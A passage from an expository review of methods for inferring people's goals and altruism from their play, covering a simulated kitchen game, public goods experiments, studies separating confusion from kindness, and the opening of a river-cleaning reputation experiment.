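| Copying the chefs' behaviour | – | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

At every altruism weight, the agent that learned from three pairs behaved almost as it would have with the true rewards. Its partner did better as the altruism weight rose, even though none of the chefs the agent had learned from had shown concern for a partner.

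As the researchers raised the altruism weight of the agent that used MAMQL, its partner did no better and sometimes did worse, because the agent was maximising a wrong estimate of what its partner wanted. Suppose chef 2 often stands in front of the pot to annoy chef 1. An observer who has seen only this pair may conclude that chef 2 likes standing there. An agent built to be kind to chef 2 would then keep that spot free instead of helping with the soup, and a higher altruism weight would strengthen this behaviour.

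MAMQL had data from only one pair, so its failure doesn't show that it is a worse method. The two policy-oriented agents offer a cleaner comparison because they differ only in which pairs they learned from. With three pairs instead of one, the error in the chef's performance fell from 0.330 to 0.025.

The kitchen experiment is better evidence about goals than about altruism. The agent's reward used the chefs' estimated intrinsic rewards, but the researchers supplied the altruism weight. The altruism error of 0.008 may also be less impressive than it looks. The true weights were so close to zero that the experiment could hardly test whether the method detects small differences in altruism. If random guessing means picking a weight between −5 and 5, as the paper's settings suggest, assuming that all three chefs were perfectly selfish would have given an error of about 0.002 or less.

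### What human players would change

The simulated players followed the altruism formula exactly and played a QRE, so these experiments show how well the methods work when the model is true. People would break several of the model's assumptions, and in some cases the resulting error would look just like a difference in altruism.

The model assumes that players know one another's goals. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who know each other, but most experiments in this field involve strangers. Suppose A cares about her partners but doesn't know that C has no use for onions. She passes to C as often as to B, so the observer concludes that she likes passing and has an altruism weight of zero. To avoid this mistake, the observer would have to estimate what A believes about C, as Ficici and Pfeffer did for players trading tiles. Mohamed and colleagues similarly suggest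 that artificial agents could start by assuming that others value the same things they do, then correct this assumption by observing how the others act.

The model also gives each player the same altruism weight towards everyone, but Leider and colleagues found that people treat friends and strangers differently when giving. Suppose B and C both gain 2 from an onion, and A passes to B 73 per cent of the time and to C 27 per cent. No single weight can explain this. If A is allowed a separate weight for each partner, her choices show only that her weight on B is higher by 1. She might be fond of B and indifferent to C, or she might enjoy passing onions, be indifferent to B and dislike C. Adding a third partner who didn't want onions would distinguish these explanations, but the number of weights to estimate grows quickly with the number of players.

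Even the weight a player gives to one person may not be constant. Under inequity aversion it depends on who is ahead, and under reciprocity it depends on what the other player did earlier. The value of an action takes account of how partners will respond, so the model can include the hope of a returned favour, but only if the description of the situation records the favour. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave altruism that depends on the situation and on past actions to future work.

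A subtler problem is that requests can make compliance look like concern for the recipient. Suppose B wants onions and asks for them, while C never asks. If A passes onions to whoever asks, she will pass often to B and rarely to C, just as she would if she cared about them. Changing partners distinguishes concern from the pleasure of giving, but the observer must also record requests to distinguish it from compliance. The observer could then check whether A helps B when B needs an onion but hasn't asked.

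Human play may also be far from any QRE. Players in the first minute of a new game can't yet predict what others will do, and those who are still learning may change their behaviour without changing their goals. Experienced players may not fit a QRE either. *M Equilibrium* (2018) describes a game in which the standard QRE formula cannot produce a set of choices that is likely to matter in practice, however noisy the players are. People also differ in how carefully they play, which distorts comparisons of what they want.

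The amount of data is another obstacle. The kitchen experiment used a million steps of play by three chefs whose goals never changed, whereas the human cooking study recorded only a few minutes from each person. In the study's first round, every player also had the same program as a partner, so the data used for its two cultural agents contain no change of partner. Rotating people among a few programs whose different goals they could see would be an easy way to add such changes, and it would bring the experiment closer to the assumption that players know their partners' goals.

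## Public goods games: inferring intentions that change from round to round

Villin and Dimitrakakis's model gives each player one set of goals and one altruism weight for the whole game. This fits poorly with public goods games, where some people contribute everything in one round and nothing in the next. In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) model players as switching between reward functions during a game. They analysed 50,390 decisions that 2,938 people made in published experiments lasting 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds. After each round, players saw how much the others had contributed on average.

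### Why a fixed preference fits badly

In the four-player game described earlier, a player with a constant weight above 0.5 on the others' payoffs should contribute everything in every round, and one with a lower weight should contribute nothing. In real groups, contributions usually start well above zero and then decline. Researchers disagree about why. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, attribute the decline more to learning than to fairness.

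Conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do, can explain part of the decline. If each of them gives slightly less than the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall round by round. But conditional cooperation cannot explain a player who goes from 20 tokens to 0 and back to 20 while the others' average stays at 10.

Experimenters often identify types of player by asking people in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. A meta-analysis that Hausladen and colleagues cite found 61.3 per cent conditional cooperators, 19.2 per cent free riders, and 10.4 per cent "triangle" cooperators, whose contributions rise with the others' up to a point and then fall. Types are harder to identify from how people actually play over repeated rounds. Earlier studies put between 18.5 and 32 per cent of behaviour in categories such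 as "confused" or "others", or treated it as random error.

### Grouping players by the shape of their contributions

Hausladen and colleagues first grouped players without assuming anything about their motives. They wanted people who behaved similarly to end up together even if they changed course at different times. Consider three invented players:

| Player | Contributions in six rounds |
|---|---|
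| A | 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 10, 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |

A and B both cooperate and then stop. But if we add up the squared differences round by round, A is closer to C (150) than to B (200).

Dynamic time warping allows one round of a player's game to match several rounds of another's, as long as the order stays the same. A's second round can match B's second, third and fourth, which brings the distance between them down to 0. A remains 150 away from C, because every possible match differs by 5. To find the best match, the method calculates

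D(i, j) = (xᵢ − yⱼ)² + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1),

where D(i, j) is the lowest total for matching the first i rounds of one player with the first j rounds of the other. Hausladen and colleagues applied this to two series at once, the player's own contributions and the average of the others'. Two people who both gave generously can therefore fall into different groups if only one of them had generous partners.

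The method discards information about timing that may help reveal motive. Someone who stops contributing in round 3 may be reacting to the other players, while someone who stops in round 10 may have noticed that nobody can respond any more. Hausladen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and the fact that similar contributions can have different motives.

They sorted the players into six clusters, a number that was partly a matter of judgement, since their measures of cluster quality favoured five. In an earlier version of the study, *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hausladen, Schubert and Engel found that ten clusters scored best but chose six because several of the ten had fewer than 30 members.

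### Inferring reward tables and the switches between them

To interpret the clusters, the researchers used hierarchical inverse Q-learning, which Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues developed to study animals (*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, 2023). It assumes that a player always follows the noisy-choice rule but can switch between several reward functions, called intentions. The chance of switching to another intention depends only on the current one. For thirsty mice in a maze, for example, the method inferred one intention that took them to the water and another that took them back to the entrance.

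In the public goods game, the state is the others' average contribution and the action is the player's own. Hausladen and colleagues divided each into five bands, so an intention is a table of 25 rewards, one for each combination. They fitted the tables by expectation-maximisation, as Gal and colleagues did with their types of deliberator. Unlike theirs, this method uses what a player did before and after each decision to estimate which intention was active, and it also estimates how often players switch intentions.

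Suppose a player contributes a lot in 90 per cent of rounds when she intends to cooperate and in 10 per cent when she intends to defect, and her intention has a 20 per cent chance of switching between rounds. At first, both intentions are equally likely. She contributes a lot, so the probability that she intends to cooperate rises to 90 per cent. The chance of a switch lowers it to 74 per cent before the next round. She then contributes little, and it drops to 24 per cent.

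Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that they had programmed to switch between intentions, and the method recovered the switches well. This check isn't possible with people, whose true intentions are unknown, so Hausladen and colleagues had to choose the number of intentions by how well the model fit the data. They chose two because adding a second intention improved predictions of held-out decisions more than adding a third, fourth or fifth.

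Their other criterion, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), is less helpful. It rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, and lower scores are better. Adding the second intention raised the BIC by 75, which at face value favours a single intention. But the reported gain in log-likelihood, 0.66, is so small that it is probably an average per decision. BIC should be calculated from the total over all decisions, so if the researchers used the average, the score greatly understates the benefit of a second intention.

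Even a clear improvement would not show that anyone switches, because the comparison pooled all the players' data. If half of them always contributed everything and the other half always contributed nothing, two reward tables would predict far better than one.

### Six clusters in ten-round games

The main results come from 362 people who played ten rounds in groups of four. The last column gives the silhouette score, which is near 1 when players are much closer to their own cluster than to any other, and near 0 when they are about as close to another cluster as to their own.

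| Cluster | Contributions | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Free riders | Low throughout | 0.47 |
| 2. Switchers | Jump between high and low | 0.00 |
| 3. Threshold switchers | Nearly everything, then a sudden and lasting drop | 0.10 |
| 4. Farsighted free riders | High at first, then falling, often to nothing near the end | 0.05 |
| 5. Unconditional cooperators | High even when others give little | 0.29 |
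| 6. Consistent cooperators | High, in groups where others also give | 0.48 |

The free riders and the two groups of cooperators kept much the same intention throughout. The threshold switchers resemble "grim trigger" players, who cooperate until someone else fails to cooperate and then never cooperate again.

The clusters explain 29.5 per cent of the variation in how people played, and 26.9 per cent of players were closer to another cluster than to their own. The evidence on stability is confusing. When the researchers repeated the clustering on random samples of players, the new clusters closely matched the originals (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Yet players returned to their original cluster only 29.9 per cent of the time, against 16.7 per cent by chance. Perhaps the numbering of the clusters changed between runs, which would make players look less stable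 than they were.

### Who the Switchers are

Hausladen and colleagues define Switchers by three measures: the players' inferred intention in one round is a poor predictor of their intention in the next, the players switch in more than 35 per cent of rounds, and their more likely intention changes at least about once every four rounds. They applied these thresholds to cluster averages, so everyone in a qualifying cluster counts as a Switcher.

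| Rounds | Players | Switchers | Group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,110 | 456 (41%) | 10, 40 or 100 |
| 10 | 362 | 123 (34%) | 4 |
| 20 | 498 | 49 (10%) | 3 to 5, with punishment |
| 30 | 968 | 0 | 4 |

Overall, 628 players, or 21.4 per cent, were Switchers. This is a poor estimate of how common such people are, because nearly three quarters of them came from the seven-round games, which were all from one study.

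Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people try both cooperation and defection at first and settle down as they gain experience. That would explain why longer games had fewer Switchers, but the games also differed in other ways. In a group of 100, one person's contribution hardly affects the average, and the average hardly changes from round to round, so players have little to respond to. The twenty-round games allowed punishment, which gives people a reason to contribute steadily. The thirty-round games had no Switchers because no cluster met all three thresholds on average, so some players there may still have switched. Clustering just the first seven rounds of those games would be a better test of whether people start by experimenting.

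### Changing intentions or tossing a coin

Switchers changed intention in 39 to 48 per cent of rounds, depending on the game. Hausladen and colleagues treat a rate near one half as a sign of continuous experimentation, but random choice would also produce that rate.

The player described earlier contributes a lot 90 per cent of the time under her cooperative intention and 10 per cent under the other. If she has a 50 per cent chance of switching intentions between rounds, her intention in one round gives no information about her intention in the next. After she contributes little, the probability that her intention was cooperative is 10 per cent, whatever she did before. The inferred intention therefore adds no information beyond her latest contribution. A single reward function under which she contributes a lot half the time would fit equally well, and further play could never distinguish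 the two. At a switching rate of 40 per cent there is a little more to learn, since each intention has a 60 per cent chance of lasting into the next round.

A player who deliberately alternated would switch in nearly every round, not in half of them. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in mice choosing between two water spouts. Under one intention, which the researchers called exploration, the mice reliably chose the opposite spout from last time. Under another, called "disengaged", they chose more or less at random after a mistake.

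The model's accuracy in predicting Switchers also suggests that their behaviour has a large random element. Its average log-likelihood for them in ten-round games was −0.72. If that is an average per decision, a fair coin toss between two contribution levels would score about the same, −0.69. In an appendix, Hausladen and colleagues describe this cluster's behaviour as "highly stochastic".

They still have reasons not to dismiss it as noise. The category is too large to ignore, and the same model identifies familiar types such as free riders without having them specified in advance. Clustering by the shape of play also grouped the Switchers separately, and they responded less to others' contributions than other players did (a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.41). But random players would respond weakly too, and a silhouette score of 0.00 is little evidence of a distinct group. The decline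 with game length could equally reflect mistakes that become rarer with practice. According to the 2025 version of the study, an earlier model by Bardsley and Moffatt found that random errors declined in this way.

Hausladen and colleagues recommend patience with partners who stop contributing, since many soon start again. This is good advice under either explanation, because if a partner is choosing at random, one low contribution doesn't predict the next. The explanation matters more to someone designing an agent. Giving an agent both reward tables and the Switchers' rate of switching would make it cooperate about half the time for no particular reason.

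### What a cooperative intention leaves out

The algorithm returns two unlabelled reward tables. To name them, Hausladen and colleagues looked for peaks in each player's contributions, checked which intention became more likely at the same time, and called it cooperative. The label describes when people contributed, and the table has no separate entry for what the other players received.

Hausladen and colleagues think the players in Cluster 4 contribute early to keep others contributing, then exploit them near the end. If so, these players are selfish throughout, but their early contributions would still count towards the cooperative intention. An agent that learned the cooperative table could therefore learn to value contributing without caring about the people who benefit.

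### An altruism term in 134 Honduran villages

Another way to explain repeated contributions is to include altruism in the formula from the start. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) did this in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, using data from 2,591 adults in rural Honduras. Participants played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five from the same village, without knowing how many rounds there would be. Each round, they received 12 lempiras and chose how much to put into a pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. Total payouts ranged from 98 to 290 lempiras, a substantial amount in a region where people typically earn about 50 a day.

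Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6. The model behind the researchers' estimates of altruism is

reward = money earned + d × √c − h × exp(−k × (c − others' average last round)²),

where c is the player's own contribution. Papamichalis and colleagues call d an altruism weight. The last term is a penalty for contributing the same as everyone else did last time, with h setting its size and k how quickly it fades as the player moves away from that average.

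The altruism term depends only on what the player gives, not on what anyone receives, and in an appendix the researchers call it warm glow. This experiment cannot distinguish warm glow from caring about what others receive. Each lempira contributed gave the other four players 1.6 lempiras in total, so a reward based on the square root of the others' gain would differ from one based on √c only in the size of d.

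Changing what the others receive would separate the motives. A contributed lempira costs the player 0.6 after her own share of the pot, so without the norm term her best contribution is (d/1.2)². The median estimate of d was about 2.8, which gives 5.4 lempiras. Suppose the experimenters doubled the others' gain without changing her own return. She would still contribute 5.4 if she enjoyed the act of giving, but 10.9 if she cared about what the others gained. Papamichalis and colleagues always doubled the pot and always used groups of five, so their data contain no such comparison.

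The estimates of d add little information beyond the contributions themselves. When the researchers replaced the square root with a more sharply or more gently curved function, d changed a great deal, but with either function the median estimate implied a contribution of 6.3 lempiras, close to the actual average of 6.4. They also state that altruism alone would lead essentially every player to contribute all 12 lempiras, but by their formula that requires a d of at least 4.2, well above the median. In their checks with the other two functions, only about 5 per cent of players reached 12.

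### Copying others and staying the course

The norm penalty was close to zero for about 96 per cent of players, but they may still have responded to one another. The term can represent only a wish to differ from the group, not a wish to match it, so the model may attribute contributions that people copied from others to altruism.

There is some evidence that players copy one another's contributions. In one analysis, an extra lempira in the others' average contribution led a player to contribute about one lempira more in the next round. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the estimate was 0.75 lempira in a second analysis and almost zero in a third. When the researchers sorted players by how they responded to others, 48.4 per cent were conditional cooperators and 8.5 per cent were free riders, but 40 per cent fitted none of the usual types.

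Papamichalis and colleagues conclude that players settle early into giving a lot or a little. They fitted a model with two hidden states, a high one in which players gave about 9.0 lempiras on average and a low one in which they gave about 4.1. The chance of staying in the same state in the next round was 97.4 per cent for the high state and 99.1 per cent for the low. Villages usually finished with high contributions if at least 60 per cent of players had started by giving more than 5.75 lempiras. Players who gave less than 5.75 tended to give more in the next round, and those who gave more tended to give less, so contributions drifted towards that amount. The researchers call it a tipping point, but contributions would move away from a tipping point.

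Although these steady states seem to conflict with the Switchers' behaviour, about 43 per cent of the villagers crossed the line of 6 lempiras at least twice in ten rounds. The Honduran model treats most such crossings as random variation around a steady level, while Hausladen and colleagues' model can treat similar jumps as changes of intention. Fitting both models to both sets of data would show whether the villagers were really more consistent than the Switchers or only looked that way because of the models.

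## Do contributors care about others or misunderstand the game?

The models in the previous section assume that players know how their contributions affect payoffs. In the standard four-player game, a player loses 0.6 tokens on each token she puts in the pot. If she wrongly believes that contributing earns her tokens, she may put in half of what she has without caring about anyone else, and her contributions will fall as she learns that she is losing tokens.

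Experimenters can test whether contributors misunderstand the game by having them play with computers. *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) is an early study that used this method. A computer gains nothing from the pot, so neither concern for others nor dislike of inequality should lead anyone to contribute. The amount people still contribute is a baseline, and only what they give human partners beyond it counts as evidence of concern.

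### Partners that gain nothing

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people fell into the same types when playing with computers as when playing with other people. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more, and people could pass the usual control questions without understanding the game. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that about half of those playing with computers were conditional cooperators, much as in games with people.

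*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) describes a much larger test, with 845 people in Lausanne. Participants stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution, from 0 to 20 tokens, by their three partners. They did this once for human partners and once for computers that chose at random, and both games paid real money.

| | With people | With computers |
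|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Contributed nothing in all 21 cases | 10% | 17% |

Only 7 per cent cooperated conditionally with people and gave computers nothing. This strict count excludes anyone who gave computers even one token in one case. Still, the average person gave people only 0.8 tokens more than she gave computers.

The form itself may have encouraged contributions, since players asked for 21 separate answers could infer that the answers should differ. The researchers gave some players a form with a zero already in every box. Leaving the zeros alone would have saved effort and money, but 70 per cent of these players changed at least one when playing with computers.

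Some players may have shared with computers out of habit, or doubted that their partners really were computers. The researchers reply that either explanation would also cast doubt on experiments with human partners, since players there could share out of the same habit or suspect a similar trick. But a habit of sharing might come from caring about people, and then subtracting what players give to computers would remove some real concern along with the confusion.

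People's cooperation may also depend more on what a partner does than on what it is. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) reached this conclusion in *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, which studied groups of three people and one artificial partner. Their study can't show how much people contribute out of confusion alone, though, because contributions still benefited the other people in the group.

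### A public goods game in disguise

Burton-Chellew and West went further and hid the other players altogether. In the method they describe in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (2022), players put virtual coins into a "black box" that pays uncertain returns. The players don't know that the box connects them to other people in an ordinary public goods game, so they can only learn from their own earnings.

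In the original experiment, players who didn't know that anyone else was involved began by putting in 40 to 50 per cent of their coins and ended at about 15 per cent in round 16. Contributions fell in nearly the same way among players who knew they were in a group and could see one another's decisions. In both versions, about 4 per cent of players still put in everything in the last round. Because some players did this without knowing that anyone else was involved, an observer of the ordinary game could be wrong to take such players for committed altruists.

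Similar averages can have different causes, and players of the ordinary game had at least read how the payoffs worked. Burton-Chellew and West acknowledge that the match does not prove those players were learning from their earnings, but also point to games in which each contributed token returns more than one token to the contributor. Selfish and altruistic players should both contribute everything in these games, yet many people initially hold some back, then contribute moderately more as the game goes on. This pattern is hard to explain by any sensible preference about others' payoffs.

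In 2022, Burton-Chellew and West replaced the hidden people with computers that chose at random, and found no significant difference in how fast players learned. They also varied how hard it was to learn. In the table, the loss is what a player gives up by putting in 20 coins instead of none. The swing is the standard deviation of her earnings due to the computers' random choices. Both follow from the payoff formula.

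| Black box | Loss | Swing | Average input, round 16 of 16 | Average input, round 40 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, return of 0.4 per coin | 12 | 3.4 | 4.7 | – |
| 3 players, return of 0.8 per coin | 4 | 6.9 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| 12 players, return of 0.4 per coin | 12 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 5.4 |

When luck hid the cost of contributing, players were still putting in about half their coins after 16 rounds, and an observer could easily have mistaken this for steady generosity. Large groups slow learning in the same way, which may help explain why Hausladen and colleagues found most of their Switchers in the games with the largest groups.

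### Earnings or other people's choices

Contributions could also fall because conditional cooperators discover that others give less than they had hoped. Ordinary experiments can't separate this from learning about the payoffs, because they usually show players both the others' contributions and their own earnings. To separate the two kinds of information, Burton-Chellew and Guérin put 616 people into groups of four for nine rounds and varied what each group saw after each round.

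| Shown after each round | Groups | Fall in contributions per round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 1.0 points |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 points |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 points |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 points |

Contributions fell from 49 to 18 per cent among players who saw only their earnings, and from 47 to 29 per cent among those who saw only what others had contributed. They fell significantly faster when players saw both than when they saw only others' contributions. A player who fully understood the game would have learned nothing new from also seeing her earnings, because she could have worked them out herself.

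The evidence against conditional cooperation is weaker. Contributions did not fall significantly faster when players saw others' contributions than when they saw nothing, but only 21 groups saw nothing, and the data are compatible with an effect of about 2 points a round. A fair-minded player who saw her own low earnings might also feel more strongly that others were taking advantage of her.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin also had everyone play one round with computers before the main game and one after it. In the first of these rounds, 82 per cent contributed, giving 41 per cent of their money on average. In the second, average contributions were between 27 and 35 per cent, depending on what players had seen during the main game. The computers had not changed, so disappointment with other people probably does not explain the fall.

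At the end, the researchers asked whether a player who wants to maximise her earnings in a single round should base her contribution on what others contribute. She should not, because each token she contributes loses her 0.6 whatever they do. Only 25 per cent of players answered correctly. Asked about their motives, 54 per cent said they wanted to make as much money as possible, 28 per cent said they wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12 per cent said they put the group first.

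Even among those who answered the earnings question correctly, 69 per cent had contributed to computers before the main game, and 49 per cent did so afterwards. They may have misunderstood something else, or contributed for reasons other than confusion.

### A quiz and a second question

In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier experiments had not explained the game well enough. They required players to answer ten control questions correctly, with feedback, before continuing. Only 2.5 per cent of players in one study and 4 per cent in another then misunderstood the game, by the researchers' measure. Players contributed significantly more to people than to computers, and the mix of player types also differed. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences play a crucial role, and suggested that people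 contribute to computers mainly because they follow social norms.

Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed to another result in the same data. In the second study, 74 per cent of players answered the comprehension question from the 2016 experiment incorrectly, even after passing the quiz. The disagreement comes down to two questions:

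- Wang and colleagues told players that the rest of the group had contributed 30 tokens, and asked how much to contribute to maximise their own benefit. The answer is 0.
- Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West asked whether the contribution that maximises a player's earnings in a round depends on what the others contribute. The answer is no.

A player could get the first question right and the second wrong if she thinks her contribution can influence the others within the same round, because the first question fixes what the others contribute. But some of the 74 per cent may have known that they should give nothing and misread the second question as asking whether their earnings depend on others, which they do.

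Strømland and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 2,042 people, in which about 40 per cent, despite passing a quiz, failed a question similar to the one Wang and colleagues used. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with fewer questions and less feedback, so could not show that their quiz had reduced confusion. Fosgaard and Wengström also note that players still gave substantial amounts to computers. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*, maintain that researchers should not use confusion to explain cooperation in these games.

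The higher contributions to people are good evidence that some players care who benefits. The quiz results are less informative, because the share of players who count as confused ranges from 4 to 74 per cent depending on the question.

### Telling players more and changing the benefit

If confusion explains most contributions, telling players how to make the most money should reduce contributions. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports an experiment in which some players were told which strategies maximised their own income and which maximised the group's. This had no significant effect on their contributions, though some may have ignored the information.

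*The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) offers stronger evidence that some contributors understand the game. About a quarter of its participants were strong conditional cooperators, who matched others' contributions only when doing so raised the group's total payoff. Someone who had misread the payoffs would be unlikely to make that distinction.

But other players seem to pay little attention to how much good they do. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024) had players in groups of four decide once how much to contribute, and raised the return on each token from 0.4 to 0.8 for every player. This cut the contributor's cost per token from 0.6 to 0.2 and doubled the other three players' combined gain from 1.2 to 2.4. The altruism weight at which contributing breaks even therefore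 falls from 0.5 to 0.08, so anyone with a weight between these values should switch from keeping everything to giving everything.

Average contributions stayed between 40 and 50 per cent. The estimated change was a fall of 0.7 percentage points, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 5 points at the usual level of confidence. Warm glow doesn't explain this either, because giving had become cheaper. Only 2.8 per cent of participants said they had not fully understood the game, but people who misunderstand something rarely realise it. Players may also have followed a rule such as "give about half". In repeated games, where people have time to learn, contributions do usually rise with the return.

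### Reciprocity that wears off

Conditional cooperation may be partly a beginner's strategy. In *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020), 134 students played a two-person game ten times, each time with a randomly chosen partner. Each player could transfer 0, 50 or 100 tokens, and the second player saw the first player's transfer before choosing. The partner received three times the amount transferred.

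Before learning their role, players stated how they would respond to each possible transfer if they moved second. These answers covered every transfer, so they did not depend on what a player expected the first mover to do. If preferences were stable, the answers should have stayed the same.

In the first round, 67 per cent of players were conditional cooperators and 22 per cent gave nothing, regardless of what the first player did. Only 30 per cent of those who began by matching every transfer exactly still used that strategy most often in the last five rounds, while 77 per cent of those who began by giving nothing still usually gave nothing. Many conditional cooperators became free riders, but almost nobody did the reverse. Even after the researchers accounted for what players believed about others' strategies, the odds of choosing a conditional strategy fell by about 16 per cent per round.

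Andreozzi and colleagues consider three explanations. Players may have learned that reciprocating loses money, retaliated after discovering that others didn't reciprocate, or cooperated early because they might meet the same people again. In some sessions, the researchers showed first movers their partner's full strategy, which should have sped up any retaliation. This made no difference, so learning seems more likely than retaliation. Fischbacher and Gächter had found stable strategies in an earlier experiment, but they asked each player for a strategy only once.

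All of these players had passed a comprehension test and practised for four rounds. Those most likely to change had also started with the clearest pattern of reciprocity, so an observer who discarded erratic players as confused would have kept this group.

### How a learner comes to look altruistic

Suppose a selfish player contributes 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 tokens over nine rounds of the standard four-player game. At first, she thinks she gets back every token she contributes, so she has no reason to prefer one amount to another. By the end, she has learned that she gets back only 0.4 of each token.

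An observer using IRL assumes that she understood the game throughout. If w is her altruism weight on each token that the others receive, contributing c tokens changes her reward by (1.2w − 0.6) × c. Under the noisy-choice rule,

probability of contributing c ∝ exp((1.2w − 0.6) × c/σ).

With σ = 1.5, a selfish player who understands the game contributes 2 tokens on average. The best-fitting weight makes the predicted average equal the observed average.

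| Rounds used | Average contribution | Inferred altruism weight |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 10 | 0.50 |
| All nine rounds | 6 | 0.35 |
| Last three rounds | 3 | 0.15 |
| Last round | 2 | 0.00 |

An agent with a weight of 0.35 would give up a token whenever that gave another player three. The player it learned from would never knowingly do this. The observer could avoid wrongly inferring altruism by setting σ to 5, but would then have to treat the steady decline in her contributions as random error. A model that allowed her intentions to change would fit the decline better, but would probably classify her early rounds as cooperative.

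The same formula shows how much confusion could matter in the Lausanne data. If everyone understood the game, an average contribution of 6.8 tokens to people would imply an altruism weight of 0.38. But players also gave computers 6.0 tokens. If they did so because they underestimated the cost of contributing, and they underestimated it equally with human partners, concern for others needs to explain only the remaining 0.8 tokens, and the weight falls to 0.03. If they instead gave to computers out of a habit of caring about people, 0.38 may be closer to the truth.

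This rough calculation treats everyone as alike and keeps σ at 1.5, but the estimate changes more than tenfold depending on why people contribute to computers. Witzig's task with no recipient served a similar purpose in dictator games, where misreading the amounts could look like altruism.

### Inferring what a learner wants

One remedy is to include learning in the model. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically, without human data, what an observer could infer about the preferences of someone who is still learning. The answer depends on how the person learns.

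Suppose the observer knows only that a player is a no-regret learner, which means her average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Regret is the reward she misses by not always taking the best action. The observer can do nearly as well as she does by guessing in each round that her previous action was the best one, but this doesn't reveal how much she values the alternatives. A player who always contributes nothing has no regret with any altruism weight up to 0.5, including a negative one, so the observer can't tell whether she is mildly altruistic, indifferent or spiteful.

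The observer can learn more if the player follows the noisy-choice rule and her estimates of the rewards approach the true ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat the share of rounds in which she has taken each action as its probability, and infer the rewards from these probabilities. Early mistakes distort the result, but count for less as she plays more rounds. If the player in the example contributed 2 tokens in each of another 91 rounds, her inferred altruism weight would fall from 0.35 to 0.06.

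This guarantee requires the observer to know how noisy her choices are, and the possible error grows when she rarely takes some actions. It also requires many rounds. The experiments that Hausladen and colleagues analysed lasted at most 30 rounds. In the harder black boxes, people were still putting in more than a quarter of their coins after 40 rounds. Discarding the early rounds would help only if players had finished learning by the later ones.

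### Looking different distances ahead

An observer who misjudges how far ahead a player plans may misread her motives, even if she understands the payoffs. Suppose that each token she contributes leads each of her three partners to contribute half a token more in the next round. Her share of those 1.5 tokens is 0.6, which equals the net cost of her own token. If she is selfish but looks one round ahead, she will be indifferent between contributing and keeping her tokens. An observer who assumes that she considers only the current round needs an altruism weight of 0.5 to explain that indifference. An observer who overestimates how far ahead a player plans can miss real concern for others, because a short-sighted player who gives out of kindness may seem to be giving to encourage her partners to contribute later.

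Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, developed a method that lets foresight vary with the situation. It trains several policies on the same learned reward. Each policy counts that reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. The method then finds the mixture of these policies that best predicts what people do in each situation.

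The researchers tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. In new episodes, it predicted 65 per cent of the pedestrians' actions and 72 per cent of the drivers', compared with 55 and 63 per cent for a standard IRL method. A program that copied behaviour did better than both, with 69 and 79 per cent.

Allowing foresight to vary improved the predictions but changed the learned reward little. The rewards learned by the two IRL methods had a correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, not far from the agreement between repeated runs of the same method. Kim and colleagues did not test sharing games, but foresight could matter more for the reward in a public goods game, where planning ahead and caring about others can lead to the same contribution. An experimenter could start by comparing contributions in earlier rounds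 with those in a round that players know is the last, when a contribution can no longer influence what anyone does next.

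## A river-cleaning game with and without names

People who fully understand a game may still contribute because others can see what they do. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* by hiding who did what in Clean Up, the game of apples and a dirty river described earlier. Researchers had mostly used Clean Up to train artificial agents.

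The 120 participants came from a participant pool at University College London and were 21.5 years old on average. They played in groups of five, and anyone could pay 4 points to take 40 points from another player. Each point was worth half a penny, and people took home about £31 on average, including a fixed £15.

Every group played two versions of the game, with seven rounds of about two minutes in each, and half the groups started with each version. In the identifiable version, each player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each of the five had recently cleaned. In the anonymous version, the other four players all had the same colour, and each player saw only her own bar. Neither version used real names, so players could only attach a reputation to a colour.

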